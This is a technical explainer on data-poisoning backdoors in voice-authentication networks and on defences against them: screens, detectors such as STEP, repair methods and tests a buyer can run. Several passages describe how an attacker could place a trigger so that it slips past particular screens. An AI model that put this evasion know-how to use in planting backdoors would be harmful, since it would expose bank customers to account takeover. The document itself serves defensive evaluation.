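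An attacker who knows about the screen can move the trigger away from the average, at the cost of matching people less well. If the trigger's embedding $t$ is at an angle $\theta$ to the average, and every speaker has the same number of recordings, its average similarity to the speakers is roughly

$$t \cdot a = \lVert a\rVert \cos\theta$$

A trigger's average similarity to the speakers falls slowly at first as the trigger moves away from the average. If the screen removes everything with a cosine above 0.9 to the average, a trigger 27 degrees away escapes, and its average similarity to the 50 speakers in the example drops only from 0.56 to 0.50. The paper describes the distance both as a cosine distance and as an ordinary straight-line distance. If it is a straight-line distance, 0.1 between vectors of length one is an angle of only about 6 degrees, and moving the trigger that far would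 barely reduce its similarity to the speakers. The defender could remove everything within 45 degrees, which would lower the trigger's average similarity to 0.40 but would probably remove some genuine voices too.

The attacker could also target only one sex. Suppose the dataset has 25 women and 25 men, with a cosine similarity of 0.4 between people of the same sex and 0.1 between a woman and a man. A trigger at the average of all 50 has a similarity of 0.51 to everyone. A trigger at the average of the women matches half as many people but more closely, with a similarity of 0.65 to each woman and 0.15 to each man. It is 38 degrees from the overall average, so the defender would have to repeat the screen for women, for men and for any other group the attacker might choose.

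### Looking for the same sound under many names

The defender can avoid this problem by finding each recording's ten closest neighbours by embedding and counting how many have another speaker's label. In a clean dataset, two recordings with nearly the same embedding usually come from the same person. But the closest neighbours of a copy of MASTERKEY's trigger are other copies, most of which have other labels. This is true wherever the attacker puts the trigger, and should also hold for different sentences in the same synthetic voice.

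VoxCeleb2's 1.1 million recordings make about 640 billion pairs, but each comparison is quick enough that one graphics card can do them all within an hour. Apparently no one has published a test of this search against these attacks. The search would also find innocent mistakes, such as one person listed under two names. Comparing cryptographic hashes is simpler still, but it finds only exact copies, so the attacker can defeat it by trimming a few milliseconds from each file.

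The same embeddings can reveal false labels. If the attacker adds a click to one speaker's recording and relabels it as another's, an untampered network will still place its embedding near the first speaker's. Kamel and colleagues note that audits and consistency checks often expose mislabeled poison, while detecting correctly labeled poison takes more sophisticated tools. Most of the triggers researchers tested on speaker identification, including the barely audible ones, relied on false labels.

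The clustering attack leaves the labels correct, so the defender has to look for the tones. A tone has all its energy at one frequency, while background noise spreads over the whole range. Analysing a recording one second at a time divides the range up to 8,000 hertz into 8,000 steps. If a tone has the same total energy as the noise, it will have about 8,000 times as much energy as the noise in its own step. Electrical hum and whining equipment will cause false alarms, but they are unlikely to correspond to groups of similar voices the way the attacker's 20 tones do. This search would miss a change in timing, such as the group-delay trigger. *GDBack* suggests that future defences look for unusual group delays directly.

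The supplier can also keep provenance records that list who made and handled each recording and include a hash computed on the day of recording. If a subcontractor later adds a trigger, the file will no longer match the hash. The hash won't expose a volunteer who poisons their own readings, because it will match the poisoned file. But if somebody later finds a trigger, the developer can use the records to remove everything from the same source and retrain.

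### A screen designed for voice authentication

In May 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues presented a screen for voice authentication that looks for one kind of trigger, which raises the pitch of the speech and adds a short, partly masked high-pitched sound. They gave each user account ten three-second recordings from LibriSpeech or VoxCeleb. They added the trigger to every recording in 5% of the accounts, and replaced half of the recordings in another 5% with an attacker's.

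The first stage measures the energy around the frequency of the added sound and counts the moments when it is unusually high. It also computes a score from the average pitch, the energy above 4,000 hertz and how much each varies. Based on these measurements, the software classifies an account as triggered or legitimate, or leaves it for a person to check. In the second stage, a speaker network turns the recordings into embeddings, and a small convolutional network sorts them into legitimate, attacked and triggered. A vote among the results determines how the account is classified.

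Mohammadi and colleagues report that the first stage missed no triggered accounts. In LibriSpeech, it wrongly flagged 30 of 2,108 other accounts and left 112 for manual checking. In VoxCeleb, it wrongly flagged 28 of 939 and left 59 for manual checking. The table gives the second stage's results.

| | LibriSpeech | VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in the test | 534 | 204 |
| Triggered cases found | 98% | 96% |
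| "Triggered" verdicts that were correct | 81% | 71% |
| Attacked cases found | 95% | 94% |
| "Attacked" verdicts that were correct | 76% | 68% |
| Reported attack success rate | 4.17% | 11.11% |

With the two datasets merged, the reported attack success rate was 15.22%. Mohammadi and colleagues compare these rates with 95% to 100% in earlier work without a defence, but they seem to measure different things. The earlier figure is how often the trigger fooled a network, while theirs appears to be the share of triggered accounts that the detector missed. Their rates are also based on very few accounts. One miss among 24 triggered accounts would give 4.17%, and one among nine would give 11.11%. Test sets of this size should contain about 27 and 10 triggered accounts, respectively.

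The study doesn't cover open-set verification, which would have required training a speaker network on the screened data, enrolling new people and measuring how often audio containing the trigger was accepted as theirs. The study also tests the screen only on the trigger it was built to find, which is one of the easiest to hear. A screen based on pitch and high-frequency energy would probably miss the group-delay trigger, which changes only the timing of the sound.

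### Inspecting and repairing a trained network

Neural Cleanse looks for a backdoor in a finished classifier by computing, for each label, the smallest change that makes the network give that label to almost any input. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small change, because the trigger already provides a shortcut to it. The method gives each label an anomaly index, which measures how far the size of its change is from the median, and treats a label with an index above 2 as suspicious.

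*GDBack* tested Neural Cleanse on a poisoned speaker-identification network. The target speaker's anomaly index was 1.71, and several untouched speakers had similar or higher values. One likely reason the target didn't stand out is that the method looks for a small pattern to add to the input, while this trigger shifts part of the sound in time.

A deployed verification network outputs only an embedding, so the defender has no labels to go through. The defender could instead search for one sound that matches as many enrolled voiceprints as possible. However, Marras and colleagues found such sounds, called master voices, even for untampered networks. Finding one would be a good reason not to deploy the network, but it wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with it.

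Developers can also try to repair a network without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *GDBack* fine-tuned a poisoned ECAPA-TDNN for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on 5% of the clean training samples. The attack success rate fell slightly on LibriSpeech and hardly changed on VoxCeleb1. The paper also tested pruning, which removes the neurons that respond least to clean speech. Light pruning left the backdoor mostly intact, and pruning heavy enough to suppress it made the network noticeably worse at identifying speakers.

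Fine-tuning on clean speech may have so little effect because no clean recording contains the trigger, so the loss does not penalize the network's response to it. Clean recordings also produce very little gradient once the network performs well on them. Mohammadi and colleagues quote better results for the pitch trigger, with fine-tuning reducing the attack success rate to about 45% and pruning to about 65%, but these come from a study of short spoken commands.

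These results all concern classifiers. Fine-tuning might work better against a universal-voice attack on verification, because training on clean audio pushes different speakers' embeddings apart. One sound can match everyone only if those embeddings are close together. A developer could check this by measuring the cosine similarity between different speakers' embeddings before and after fine-tuning.

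Another option is to process the audio before it reaches the network. In *GDBack*, when the phases of incoming speech were slightly randomised, ECAPA-TDNN still identified clean speakers 98.9% of the time, but the trigger also worked 99.7% of the time. Converting the audio to 8,000 samples per second cut accuracy on clean speech to 10.3%, and the trigger still worked 91.8% of the time.

### Testing each call with STEP

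Wang and colleagues presented their detector, STEP, in March 2026. It checks each incoming recording and needs only the system's decisions, without access to the network or its training data. Its premise is that triggers respond to disturbance differently from speech. Some keep working when another voice is mixed in, and others stop working after a small distortion that would hardly affect a real speaker. For each recording, STEP proceeds as follows:

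1. It records the system's decision on the original audio.
2. It mixes the audio with clean speech from other recordings, at three mixing levels and with five recordings per level, and notes how often the decision changes at each level.
3. It distorts the original audio in 11 ways, for example by adding noise or echoes, filtering it or changing its speed, and notes each time whether the decision changes.
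4. Two anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual the results of steps 2 and 3 are.
5. It combines the two scores and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold, which the defender sets for an acceptable rate of false alarms.

The score that varies less among clean recordings gets more weight. If $\sigma_B$ is the standard deviation of the mixing score and $\sigma_P$ that of the distortion score, the mixing score's weight is

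$$\beta = \frac{1/\sigma_B^2}{1/\sigma_B^2 + 1/\sigma_P^2}$$

For instance, if the standard deviation is 0.1 for the mixing score and 0.2 for the distortion score, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A recording with a mixing score of 0.9 and a distortion score of 0.3 has a total of 0.78.

Wang and colleagues report their results mainly as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen recording with a trigger gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

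In the main tests, on an x-vector network that identified 251 speakers, STEP averaged 97.9% over seven kinds of trigger. The method needed both of its parts. Mixing alone reached 99.8% for a tone but only 56.6% for an emotional voice, while distortion alone reached 89.5% for the tone and 94.4% for the emotional voice. The best competing method, STRIP, also mixes recordings but needs the network's output probabilities, and it averaged 90.4%. The attacker in these tests had poisoned 20% of the training data, which may have made the triggers' effects unusually strong and easy to detect.

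The one test of STEP on open-set verification used the clustering attack and a d-vector network trained on TIMIT. STEP detected the triggers with an AUROC of 99.8% and an EER of 1.2%. This EER is the detector's, so at the threshold where its two error rates are equal, STEP misses 1.2% of the triggers and wrongly flags 1.2% of the clean recordings.

SCALE-UP, a simpler method, exceeded 98% in the same test. It makes the recording louder in five steps, up to twice the original amplitude, and checks whether the decision stays the same. In the main tests it did no better than guessing, because the software adjusted every recording to a standard level, which cancelled the change in volume. The d-vector code omits this adjustment. A company would therefore need to know how its software handles volume before relying on SCALE-UP.

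STEP has not been shown to work against MASTERKEY, and there is reason to doubt that it would. A tone is very unlike speech, so it plausibly keeps its effect when someone else's voice is mixed in. MASTERKEY's trigger is a voice, so mixing in another voice should disrupt it much as it disrupts a real customer's voice, and mild distortion should leave both recognisable. However, STEP detected emotional-voice triggers well in speaker identification, so a trigger made of speech is not always hard to detect.

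Wang and colleagues leave open what an attacker who knows about STEP could do. They argue that a trigger strong enough to survive the distortions would tend to dominate the mixtures, which would expose it. MASTERKEY's trigger may avoid this dilemma, since real voices survive the distortions without dominating the mixtures.

### What a 1.2% false-alarm rate means

At a false alarm rate of 1.2%, a bank that received 100,000 genuine calls a day would get 1,200 false alarms. If ten more calls contained a trigger, STEP would probably flag all ten, but only about one alarm in 120 would be real. The highest EER in the identification tests, 8.5% for the pitch trigger, would mean about 8,500 false alarms a day. Real phone calls are noisier than TIMIT's studio recordings, so a bank would have to measure its own false alarm rate.

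Whether 1,200 alarms are too many depends on how the bank responds to them. Investigating each one as possible fraud would overwhelm a small team. But if an alarm only led to an extra security question, 1.2% of callers would lose a few seconds. The bank could also run STEP only on calls that pass the voice check, since the others are rejected anyway.

Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to 0.01% would leave ten false alarms a day. Neither the AUROC nor the EER measures how many triggers STEP would still find at that threshold, so a company should ask for this figure at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate.

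STEP also sends 26 altered versions of each recording through the network, which comes to 2.6 million a day for this bank. Wang and colleagues point out that the network can process them in batches, so the caller would not have to wait 26 times as long.

### Controls at the point of use

Some protections don't require finding the backdoor. If only one tone matches each user, a limit of three verification attempts reduces the clustering attack's success rate on TIMIT from 63.5% to about 9.5%. The limit hardly affects an attack whose single trigger passes on the first try.

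Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops anyone who has only a fixed recording. Kamel and colleagues note that such prompts reduce the risk of replay but make the service less convenient. A tone played alone would also fail if the system checks the words. It could still work if the attacker played it quietly while speaking the phrase, although the attacker's voice might weaken its effect.

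Asking speakers to say a random phrase is a weaker defense against MASTERKEY, whose synthetic voice also worked with sentences that were not in the poisoned data. The attacker would have to produce the requested phrase in that voice within a few seconds, but voice-conversion software could do this from the attacker's own speech. In the attack by Zhao and colleagues, the trigger is the attacker's natural voice, so the attacker might be able to say the phrase without any software.

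Playback detectors check for traces of a loudspeaker, room acoustics that don't fit the call, and a lack of the natural variation in live speech. If an attacker plays a synthetic voice into a phone, either a playback detector or a synthetic speech detector may flag it. But an attacker who feeds audio directly into the call leaves no trace of a loudspeaker, and someone speaking live leaves no trace of a loudspeaker or of synthesis. Kamel and colleagues describe existing detectors as largely reactive, and attackers have learned to design audio that fools the detector and the speaker network at once.

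A second factor, such as a PIN or a code sent to the customer's phone, works against every trigger because it doesn't depend on the speaker network. If a trigger passed for 80% of customers and the attacker had the PINs of 1% of them, the attacker could open 0.8% of the accounts. But the second factor has to be independent of the voice check. Guo and colleagues list changing passwords and contact details among the things an attacker could do once accepted. If callers can change the phone number on an account by voice alone, an attacker can have the next code sent to their own phone.

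A bank could also compare accepted calls with each other. The main advantage of a universal trigger over a cloned voice is that one sound opens many accounts, so its embedding will keep appearing under different customers' names. The bank could compute the embeddings with a second speaker network from another supplier and look for a voice used to claim, say, five different identities. This would also catch an ordinary fraudster who uses their own voice on many accounts. It would miss an attacker who targets only one or two, and it would require the bank to keep voice data from calls, which customers or regulators may not accept.

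The system could also require the second network to accept a caller before letting them in. A trigger that one network learned from poisoned data should have little effect on a network trained on other data. This is less certain for MASTERKEY, whose synthetic voice was accepted as more than half of the users on two untampered networks. Genuine customers would also fail more often, because either network could reject them.

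### Tests for a buyer

A buyer of data has an advantage over a buyer of a finished model because the poisoned recordings contain the trigger. After training, the developer can enrol a few hundred people from outside the dataset and compare every purchased recording with each of their voiceprints. An ordinary recording should match few of them. If a backdoor like MASTERKEY's has worked, each copy of the trigger will match most of them, so the developer only needs to listen to the recordings that match the most voiceprints.

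Someone who buys a finished model has to guess at the trigger, but can still measure how much damage any single sound could do. Take the voiceprints $v_1, \dots, v_K$ of many people, scaled to length one, and form the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k v_k^\top$$

Let $\lambda$ be its largest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute in seconds. For any sound with an embedding $t$ of length one, the average of the squared similarities $(t \cdot v_k)^2$ is at most $\lambda$. If the sound passes for a share $p$ of the users at threshold $T$, that average is at least $pT^2$. Therefore

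$$p \le \frac{\lambda}{T^2}$$

For 567 people with a cosine of 0.1 between any two, $\lambda$ is about 0.10, and at a threshold of 0.7 no sound can pass as more than about 21% of them. In a crowded network, where any two people have a cosine of 0.6, $\lambda$ is about 0.6, and at a threshold of 0.75 the formula doesn't limit how many people a sound can pass as. The buyer then can't use the formula to rule out a universal trigger, though this doesn't prove there is a backdoor.

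The buyer can also play test sounds to the model. The d-vector network that Zhao and colleagues used divides its input into 40 frequency bands, so one tone in each band would be a reasonable start for a similar network. The buyer should add clicks, everyday noises and an average synthetic voice, and play the voices of ordinary strangers for comparison.

The first five tests in the table require the training data, while a buyer of a finished model can run the other four.

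| Test | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Listening to a sample of recordings | quiet triggers, and rare ones outside the sample |
| Clustering each speaker's recordings, or removing those near the dataset's average | faint tones over speech; triggers placed away from the average |
| Looking for similar recordings with different labels | triggers added to correctly labeled speech |
| Looking for steady tones | clicks, changes in timing, emotional or synthetic voices |
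| Comparing purchased recordings with new people's voiceprints after training | triggers that work for few people, or that are mixed with speech |
| Measuring the EER on clean speech | any backdoor that leaves normal performance unchanged |
| Computing the limit $\lambda/T^2$ | triggers for small groups; customers unlike the people tested |
| Playing tones, noises and synthetic voices | any trigger the buyer didn't think of |
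| Running STEP on test recordings | triggers that respond to disturbance like normal speech |

A backdoor aimed at one or two customers would be the hardest to find in a finished model. It would hardly affect the EER or the limit on universal triggers, and the buyer would detect it only by playing the right sound against the right person's voiceprint.
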